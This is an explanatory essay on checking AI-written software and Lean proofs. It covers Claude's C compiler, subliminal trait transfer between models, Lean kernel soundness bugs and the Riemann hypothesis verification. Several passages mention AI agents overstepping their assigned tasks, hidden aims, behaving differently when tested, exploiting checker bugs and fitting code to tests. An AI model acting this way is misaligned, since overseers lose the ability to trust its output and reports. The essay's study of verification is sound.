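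To ask for the largest number in a list, the programmer writes that the result must be in the list and that no number in the list may exceed it. For the list 3, 7, 5, only 7 meets both conditions. If the programmer forgot the first one, 8 and 1,000 would also qualify, and the model could pick any of them. Djinnlang prevents this by requiring a proof that the conditions leave no choice. Let pre(x) mean that x is an allowed input, and q(x, o) that the output o meets the conditions for x. The model must prove that for every x, o₁ and o₂:

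pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

Any two outputs that meet the conditions for the same allowed input must be equal. The model must also prove that every allowed input has at least one acceptable output, which exposes contradictory conditions. Once the checking tool has accepted everything, people don't need to read the code, and they can delete it and have a model write it again.

The programmer can still ask for the wrong thing. Someone who wrote the second condition backwards would get a fully proved program that finds the smallest number. The conditions also don't cover speed, so Henniger and colleagues warn that a model could write code that is deliberately slow on some inputs or leaks a secret through its timing. A fault in the checking tool would be worse, since nobody would be reading the code.

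### A C compiler written by Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which AI built one of the lower layers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel for two weeks without internet access. They produced a 100,000-line C compiler for just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

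Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and the test could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

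The agents never got their compiler to produce a small enough version of one part of the kernel's startup code for PC processors. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for it, and theirs took more than 60, so they made the compiler call GCC for that part. The programs their compiler produced were also less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

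Outsiders soon found more problems. *CCC vs GCC*, by harshanu, compared the compiler with GCC on two virtual machines, and mindaslab (2026) summarised the results under the same title. The new compiler translated every C file in the kernel, but the translated files could not be joined into one program. Carlini had warned that the agents' tools for the last stages of building a program were still buggy, and had used GCC's in his own demonstration. The database program SQLite worked correctly when built with the new compiler, but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than when built with GCC. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, by Chips and Cheese, ran the compiler on a standard set of benchmarks, and one of the programs it built, a version of GCC, crashed every time.

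Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, saw a report that the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, another tool from his group. He then ran YARPGen himself, used a program to shrink each failing test to a few lines, and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the fault. One fault involved conversions between integer sizes. Converting 256 to an 8-bit number leaves 0, which counts as false in C. When simplifying a condition, the compiler sometimes ignored the conversion, so it could treat that 0 as 256, which counts as true.

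After 11 repairs, about 200,000 tests from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith found no more miscompilations. Regehr does not program in Rust, the language the compiler is written in, and did not try to understand the repairs. But he did need to know C's rules, because Codex once went badly wrong trying to repair a test that contained undefined behaviour, and he had to notice this and discard the work.

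This is good evidence that an expert can check and improve a large program without reading it. But Regehr had a written standard for C, two mature compilers to compare it against, and test generators that his group had spent years developing. Most programs that people request from agents have none of these. Regehr also expects faults to remain in the parts of C that his tools do not generate.

Random testing of GCC and LLVM mostly finds bugs in their optimisers, but Regehr writes that most of the faults he found in Claude's compiler were the sort a person might make after reading the C standard carelessly. The compiler could be made to work for C in general. Before testing it, Regehr could not rule out that the agents had fitted it too closely to its original tests for that to be possible. Newer models would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but an agent that works until its tests pass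 can still leave errors in code the tests don't cover.

### Second opinions and hidden aims

Comparing compilers works well because separate teams wrote them. Anyone can easily ask two AI models for the same program and compare the results, but the models have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistake. If the request was vague, the results may differ only because the models made different reasonable choices.

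An accidental compiler bug doesn't depend on who is looking for it, but an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. changkun, in an essay on Thompson's lecture and AI, recounts that agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations took actions outside their assigned tasks in July 2026. This doesn't prove that they had aims of their own, because an agent can also overstep while pursuing the task it was given. But if a system did have such aims, passing many random tests would be much weaker evidence about it than about a compiler.

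More capable models reduce some of these differences and leave others:

| Property | How agents differ from compilers | What more capable models change |
|---|---|---|
| Precise specification | The request is usually incomplete | They can ask about gaps and draft a specification, but a person must still decide what they want |
| Same output for the same input | Output usually varies | Little, but variation matters less if every version meets the specification |
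| Human text remains the source | Generated code usually takes over | They make it cheaper to rebuild a program from its specification |
| Distribution of errors | Errors depend on the request and the tests | They make fewer errors, but people may look less carefully for the rest |
| Independent implementations | Models share much of their training material | They produce second versions cheaply, without making them independent |
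| Aims of its own | Possible | They could hide such aims better |

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this can pass on traits that don't appear in the text, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student then tended to name the same animal as its favourite.

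*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) explains that subliminal learning at first seemed to require a teacher and a student model that had started from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's output moves its weights toward the teacher's, even if the output has nothing to do with the trait being passed on.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about how robust this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. In their most successful run with the model's standard opening instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. When they tested it without those instructions, the share fell to 13 percent.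 The effect did not appear when they trained all of the weights, so they called it fragile. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, then did produce the effect by training all of the weights, after adjusting the settings and using up to a million examples.

Tang and colleagues found that traits can also pass between different models, though usually more weakly. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students met this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14 percent met it, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Most of this work concerns harmless preferences in small models, but *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also studies teachers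 instructed to give malicious responses.

Sutter (2025), in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”*, quotes Schneier's view that each phase of training compounds earlier compromises, which he likens to Thompson's attack. An online essay, *Is a self iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson style trojans*, explicitly compares training data to source code and the trained model to the compiler's binary. In both cases, a person could read all of the source code or training data and find nothing wrong. It also matters in both cases whether the two compilers or models are related. Wheeler wanted a second compiler from an unrelated source, and student models usually pick up less from an unrelated teacher model.

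But Thompson designed his alteration to copy itself in full every time. Traits pass on partially and unpredictably, and these experiments followed them for only one step, from a teacher to a student. The signal is also in the training data, whereas Thompson's source code contained no trace of his alteration. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, matching only how often each number had come first in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. An auditor could compare such frequencies with an ordinary model's, but could not tell from them that the difference stood for a love of elephants.

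Wheeler's test has no direct equivalent here, because nobody expects students of two different teachers to come out identical. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report a finding that may help auditors. For teachers whose internal activity they had changed directly, the adjustments that the resulting data would cause in a model correlated with that change. As *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes, nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will pass from teacher to student, and an early remedy works only if the trainers already know the trait.

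### Which lessons carry over

Many methods for checking compilers also work on AI-written programs. People can compare independent versions, shrink a failing test until somebody understands it, and require a proof when they can specify exactly what the program should do. Regehr's experience shows how well these methods can work when good tests already exist.

People may still need to read some of the code that agents write. Most programmers could ignore machine code because one standard defined C and millions of people relied on the same few compilers, so one repair helped them all. An agent may write a program that only one company uses. No other customers will find its faults, and no standard defines what it should do. A few thousand specialists can maintain everyone's compilers, but each of these programs needs someone who knows what it is for and can tell when it is wrong.

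That person should read more of the code for some programs than for others. Böckeler weighs how much damage a fault could do, how likely it is, and how likely she is to catch it. She asks programmers whether they would release 5,000 lines of new code if they were going to be on call when something broke. At a minimum, she wants to keep track of the tests.

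## What did people have to know to check AI-written proofs in 2026?

In 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept proofs that nobody could read through. They were better placed than someone who asks an agent for a program, because a theorem usually has a precise statement and software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

The main language for this is Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Rewriting a proof in such a language, or *formalising* it, used to be slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. In October OpenAI released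 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

### How a small program checks a huge proof

People who use Lean rarely write out every logical step. They or an AI give instructions such as "simplify this equation", and a large, complicated part of Lean turns these into a complete proof. Lean's much smaller kernel then checks every step, as Coq's kernel does.

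Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. The next step concludes from these two facts that 12 is even. The kernel checks that the second fact meets the condition in the first, then accepts the conclusion. If the step had concluded from the same two facts that 14 is even, the kernel would have rejected it, even though 14 is even.

The kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step, so the code that checks a ten-line proof can also check 17 million lines. A longer proof takes more time and memory to check but doesn't add to what people have to trust. How the proof was found doesn't matter either. Even if an AI guessed wildly for weeks, or the large part of Lean that prepares proofs had bugs, an invalid step would still have to pass the kernel's check.

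The trusted base includes the compiler and runtime behind the kernel, the processor, and *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, but a proof can add more. Users can have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether someone has left a gap in the proof, marked with the word `sorry`.

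### Is it the right theorem?

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains four questions that people should ask before they trust AI-written Lean code. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does the code prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

To illustrate the first question, he gives a statement of this form:

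```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This Lean statement is false, though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers x, y and z make xⁿ + yⁿ equal to zⁿ. `ℕ` stands for Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement without an error, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

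People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had added the condition x < 0, the statement would be true only because no natural number is below 0. Lean would then accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat.

Lean also has its own conventions, and a good mathematician who doesn't know them can misread a statement, just as the C programmer misread the overflow test. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, because the answer has to be a natural number, and dividing by 0 also gives 0.

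A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a short statement quickly if it uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, and human experts have reviewed them carefully. But many theorems need concepts that Mathlib doesn't have yet. One proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code just to state the conjecture.

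The classification of finite simple groups shows how much can be left for people to check. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file that states the theorem depends on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

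He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If somebody had defined one of the 26 groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This argument gives less protection against a list that is too long, because "Every finite simple group is on this list" stays true when someone adds things that don't belong there.

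Sometimes the Lean code leaves out the paper's main result. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper gives a claimed proof, in every dimension, of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive but different result. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it had.

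Sloppy descriptions are common on a smaller scale too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files of the hobby site behind it. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

A formal statement can also match the paper perfectly but describe a different problem from the one people cared about. In September OpenAI announced, with a Lean proof, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seemed eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. To judge whether the loophole matters, someone has to know why mathematicians posed the problem, which skill in Lean doesn't teach.

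### From compiled code to a trusted result

Answering the second question can require a very large computer, because the code has to be compiled. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code can in theory delete the user's files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

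A project can compile without Lean having checked the proof. If the build doesn't include the file with the main theorem, it can succeed even when that file is full of errors. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, includes checking that the file is part of the build.

The third question is whether any code changes the meaning of the statement. For instance, a project could define its own version of a standard function and prove an easy theorem about that instead. To rule this out, a tester writes a separate file that contains only the desired statement and imports only Mathlib. A program called `comparator` then checks that the project proves exactly this statement, using the same definitions.

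The list of axioms catches another kind of fault. Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a proof of a few lines beside the blue marks that indicate success in Lean's editor. Trail of Bits, the security company where Ilunga works, had found the underlying bug while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. For one very unusual operation on text, Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's definition of the operation. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

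The proof used an option that tells Lean to accept the results of its compiled code, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The error did not come from the kernel. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth entry after the three standard ones. They would have had to know that three was the normal number to notice the problem, but could have done so without understanding the bug.

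### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's last question concerns *soundness bugs*, faults that let a proof checker accept a proof of something false. One became public in July 2026.

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. If the number is even, the procedure halves it, and if it is odd, the procedure multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception or a proof.

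On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a second checker Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of "false", which showed that it relied on a fault in the kernel and established nothing about Collatz. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after he reported the fault.

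*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain complicated kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check elsewhere. The false proof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the part that the kernel didn't check. Nanoda's bug and a fix for it had been public for about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old.

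Kumar thought this was probably a coincidence, but he could not exclude that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs at around the same time. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. It is still reasonable to worry about this, because an agent that has to produce a proof and keeps failing might find it easier to trick the checker.

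A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. Someone had to know the code's history to see how independent the checkers were, as with Wheeler's choice of a second compiler.

### Checkers that come with a proof

The Lean team added the false proof to its tests and made nanoda a default part of its online comparison service. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used a security-specialised AI to search the kernel and found more bugs, which the Lean team fixed. Others wrote new checkers, and a public collection now contains 36. But more checkers and more bug hunting can't rule out remaining bugs.

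Breitner wanted a checker that was proven never to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working on this for years with lean4lean but hadn't finished. On 30 July, Breitner explained a different idea to Claude. For each proof, the checker would produce a new justification of every step it took, written in a simpler logical system based on set theory, so people would not have to trust the checker as a whole.

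After a few weeks, this checker could handle a good part of Mathlib. But it needed so much extra bookkeeping that Breitner saw it would never be fast enough and abandoned it. He then set out to prove a checker correct once and for all, as CompCert's developers had done with a compiler. Claude wrote the new checker, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's supervision, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes as heavy.

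Con-leche's proof shows that everything the checker accepts can be read as a collection of true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche can never accept one, provided that set theory is free of contradictions, which nearly all of mathematics already assumes. The proof covers Lean's logic as well as the checker's code. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

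Con-leche still has weak points. Lean's ordinary kernel checked its proof, so a soundness bug in the kernel could have let a faulty proof through. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but Claude wrote the proof, and models can find such bugs. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where Ilunga's company had found its mismatch. To guard against bugs there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. This version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, so a single bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

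Claude did most of the writing, but Breitner decided what "correct" should mean, recognised that his first design was a dead end, and knew which parts of Lean's logic were likely to cause trouble. He had worked on Lean and similar systems long before this project. Someone without that background could have asked Claude for a verified checker and received a proof of something less useful without being able to tell the difference.

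### Do second checkers catch anything?

Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He points out that one such checker, Nanoda, also accepted the Collatz disproof. Independent checking also requires a record of every proof step, which takes up a lot of memory.

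Paulson would rather make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and one of those rules contained the bug. In Isabelle and its relatives, developers derive such definitions from a few basic principles. The work is tedious, but a mistake outside the kernel can't make the kernel accept a falsehood. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems.

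De Moura published his account of the same event two days later and drew the opposite lesson. A false proof had needed separate bugs in two programs, and a current version of nanoda would have rejected it. Nanoda also caught all the other kernel mistakes that Selsam's search found.

These later cases answer much of Paulson's objection by showing that a second checker can reject proofs the kernel would accept. They came from a deliberate search, though, and Paulson could reply that nobody has yet used a second checker to catch a false proof whose author believed it. That point was strong when people wrote proofs by hand and would hit a kernel bug only by accident, but it is weaker now that an AI can search for bugs and produce millions of lines around one of them.

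Paulson's case for a smaller kernel holds, and Lean's developers seem to agree with much of it. Breitner's work on a checker, since abandoned, also produced a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from five basic ones, which is the kind of derivation Paulson recommends. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels whose rules people could check more easily.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

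All of this was in place when Alpöge released his 17 million lines, eight days after Buzzard had published his questions.

The first question was already settled, because Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In ordinary notation, the statement in Mathlib amounts to this, for every complex number s:

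ζ(s) = 0 and s ≠ −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1 ⇒ Re(s) = ½

Every zero of ζ must have a real part of exactly one half, except the zeros at the negative even numbers. Mathlib writes those numbers as −2(n + 1) for a natural number n. The "+ 1" is needed because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which is also what made the Fermat statement wrong. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. A number theorist who has learned some Lean can follow all this in a few minutes.

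Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the first checks with Claude's coding agent and posted the results as they came in. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with their definitions. Nanoda accepted the full proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and Con-leche accepted it at 21:19, after just over three minutes.

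Somebody who didn't know the checking programs could have mistaken some of their results for signs that the proof was wrong. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof because it contained a kind of definition they didn't support, though a newer version of con-leche did. Five files made lean4lean reach its step limit, but passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

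By the next afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a file of about 60 gigabytes. The export contains only the logical steps, so no malicious code in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checkers that read it. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib. Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers from outside the project accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

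Claude helped find the proof, wrote one of the main checkers and helped Sutherland run the tests. Depending on Claude for everything would have been worrying, but Bailey's checker, nanoda, predates these events, people in many places repeated the build, and anyone with a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks on the published files.

People needed to understand number theory only for the statement, not for the proof itself, and others had done that work in advance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises comments by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Very few people could have reviewed it in the traditional way, and it would have taken them years.

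### When the written proof is a different one

Many AI-written results come as both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean may not have checked the argument in the paper, even when the theorem is right, although readers naturally assume it has.

The first example is a school-level theorem, which says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers wrote a deliberately bad proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least 0. The factorisation is wrong, because when x is 0 this product is −1 but the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave the bad proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors instead. Anyone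 who relied on Lean's check would have thought that the bad proof was sound.

The AI keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument contains a mistake, the code has to depart from that argument for Lean to accept it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. (The first derivative measures how fast something changes, the second measures how fast that rate changes, and so on.) The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma. In a second place, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method.

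GPT-6 Astra described each of these discrepancies in just over three minutes. Its answers alone are weak evidence, because the researchers had told it that they suspected a mistranslation. They also worked through both passages themselves, work they call delicate and very time-consuming. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, but they conclude that the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

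They also argue on theoretical grounds that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The argument concerns the worst case, so a mathematician can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version.

The mismatch matters most to people who want to use part of a paper. Someone who cites the lemma with four extra derivatives could reasonably think Lean supports it, but it doesn't. Alpöge avoided the problem by releasing no written proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the true figure was about 60,000.

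### A proof that people can read

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a version of the same hypothesis. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Masullo had started the work 12 years earlier and had used no AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the proof for months. About eight hours after publishing the draft, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models.

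Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps, and Masullo had wanted another year to fix them before he published, so the episode isn't a fair comparison of human and machine. But it does show a way to check proofs without Lean or a vetted formal statement. An AI can read hundreds of pages in an hour and object to a particular step. A specialist can then decide whether the objection is right, which is far less work than finding it.

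When AI models check a proof, one confirmed error that nobody can repair is enough to reject it, but the proof may still be wrong even if several models find no errors. A Lean proof gives much stronger assurance but much less argument that a person can read. Mathematicians can have both the assurance and a readable argument if someone does the work of explaining the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker result.

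Some mathematicians consider a certificate unsatisfying without that work. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that mathematicians come to know a theorem by attacking it until they have convinced themselves, which also sharpens their intuition. This describes well how mathematicians learn, but it is a weaker objection to the certificate. Mathematicians have long cited theorems they never checked themselves, and several independent programs are a better authority than one tired referee. Still, if everyone stopped attacking proofs, fewer people would have the intuition to notice that a formal statement was subtly wrong.

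### Four kinds of skill

A referee who knew the field used to certify a proof by reading the paper, understanding what it claimed and following the argument. In 2026 this job split into tasks for different people. Nobody has counted those people, so the figures here are guesses, with Mathlib's 700 or so contributors and the 36 checkers as a rough guide to scale.

| Task | What a person must know | People able to do it |
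|---|---|---|
| Compile the code and run the checkers | Some programming, and how to read the checkers' results | Tens of thousands, if they can get a large enough machine |
| Compare a Lean statement with the intended theorem | Lean's conventions and the relevant mathematics | Perhaps a thousand or two overall, but only a handful in some fields |
| Write or repair a checker | The logic behind Lean and careful programming | A few dozen |
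| Explain why the theorem is true | The field in depth | For the Riemann proof, perhaps nobody yet |

Running the checks is the easiest task to hand over to AI, as Sutherland did, and the main obstacle is hardware. De Moura warns that current external checkers will not be able to handle the largest projects. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

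Few people maintain checkers, which is less alarming than it looks because one repair to the kernel protects every theorem in Lean. But the Lean team could fix the July bug in an hour only because its members already knew the kernel well. If they had all moved on to other things, an AI might have proposed a repair just as quickly, but nobody could have judged it.

Reading statements doesn't scale in this way, because each new theorem needs a reader who knows both Lean and the subject. Sometimes the author is that person. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to formalise his own research papers, and he has published instructions so that others can do the same without being Lean experts. An author knows what the theorem should say but may overlook one of Lean's conventions. When an AI has written both the paper and the code, there may be no author who knows what the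 theorem should say.

AI can help people check a Lean statement by translating it back into English or by looking for odd special cases such as 0. It can also prove small test facts about a new definition, for example that a newly defined group has the right number of elements. A mathematician can then compare each of these short facts with what they already know. For the 26 sporadic groups, they could check the number of elements against reference books.

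Checking formal statements and definitions also goes better when people do it before there is a proof. Experts had reviewed Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis when no proof was in sight and nobody was in a hurry. For the classification of finite simple groups, the proof came first, and about 5,600 lines of definitions still needed a careful reading.

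## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check it?

The people who checked the Riemann proof learned mathematics and programming before an AI could do most of it. People who learn these subjects with an AI's help may be less able to check its work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among operators of automated industrial plants in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who regularly controls a process by hand can bring it to a new setting with a few small adjustments. After years of only watching, the same operator is likely to overshoot and correct repeatedly. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than before.

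Bainbridge added that people are bad at watching for rare events, and that their attention drops after about half an hour. She asked how a person can tell whether a computer's decision is right if the computer makes the decisions because people can't make them well enough. She also noticed that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run plants by hand, which the next generation would never have done.

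Her argument contains three claims that each need separate evidence. Experienced people may lose a skill through disuse, which is deskilling in the strict sense. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. And the ability to check may decline more than other skills, so that people who can still do a job become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes in it.

### Learning a new library with an AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much developers learn when an AI helps them with something new. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of programming experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran. A randomly chosen half had a chat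 assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Both groups could search the web. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

The quiz covered three skills that Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI: finding errors in code, reading code, and understanding the ideas behind the library. They left out writing code because an AI or a web search can easily correct the details. The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a slightly larger gap. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in a hundred. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which was not a significant difference, although four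 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups had read a similar amount of code, but the group without AI had dealt with more errors, a median of three per person against one. Some of those errors teach a programmer how Trio works. Suppose someone writes the timer's one-second pause like this:

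```python
trio.sleep(1)
```

If a programmer calls Python's `asyncio.sleep()` without putting `await` before it, the program carries on without pausing and Python prints a warning. A programmer who has worked out what that warning means will probably recognise the same mistake in code that an AI wrote. If the assistant puts `await` in the right place from the start, the programmer may never find out why it is there. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people acquire a skill by trying, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings.

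The overall gap is more reliable than the difference between question types, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned on comparing question types and the 14-question quiz has only a few of each.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how people had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
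| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or confirm that the code was right | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

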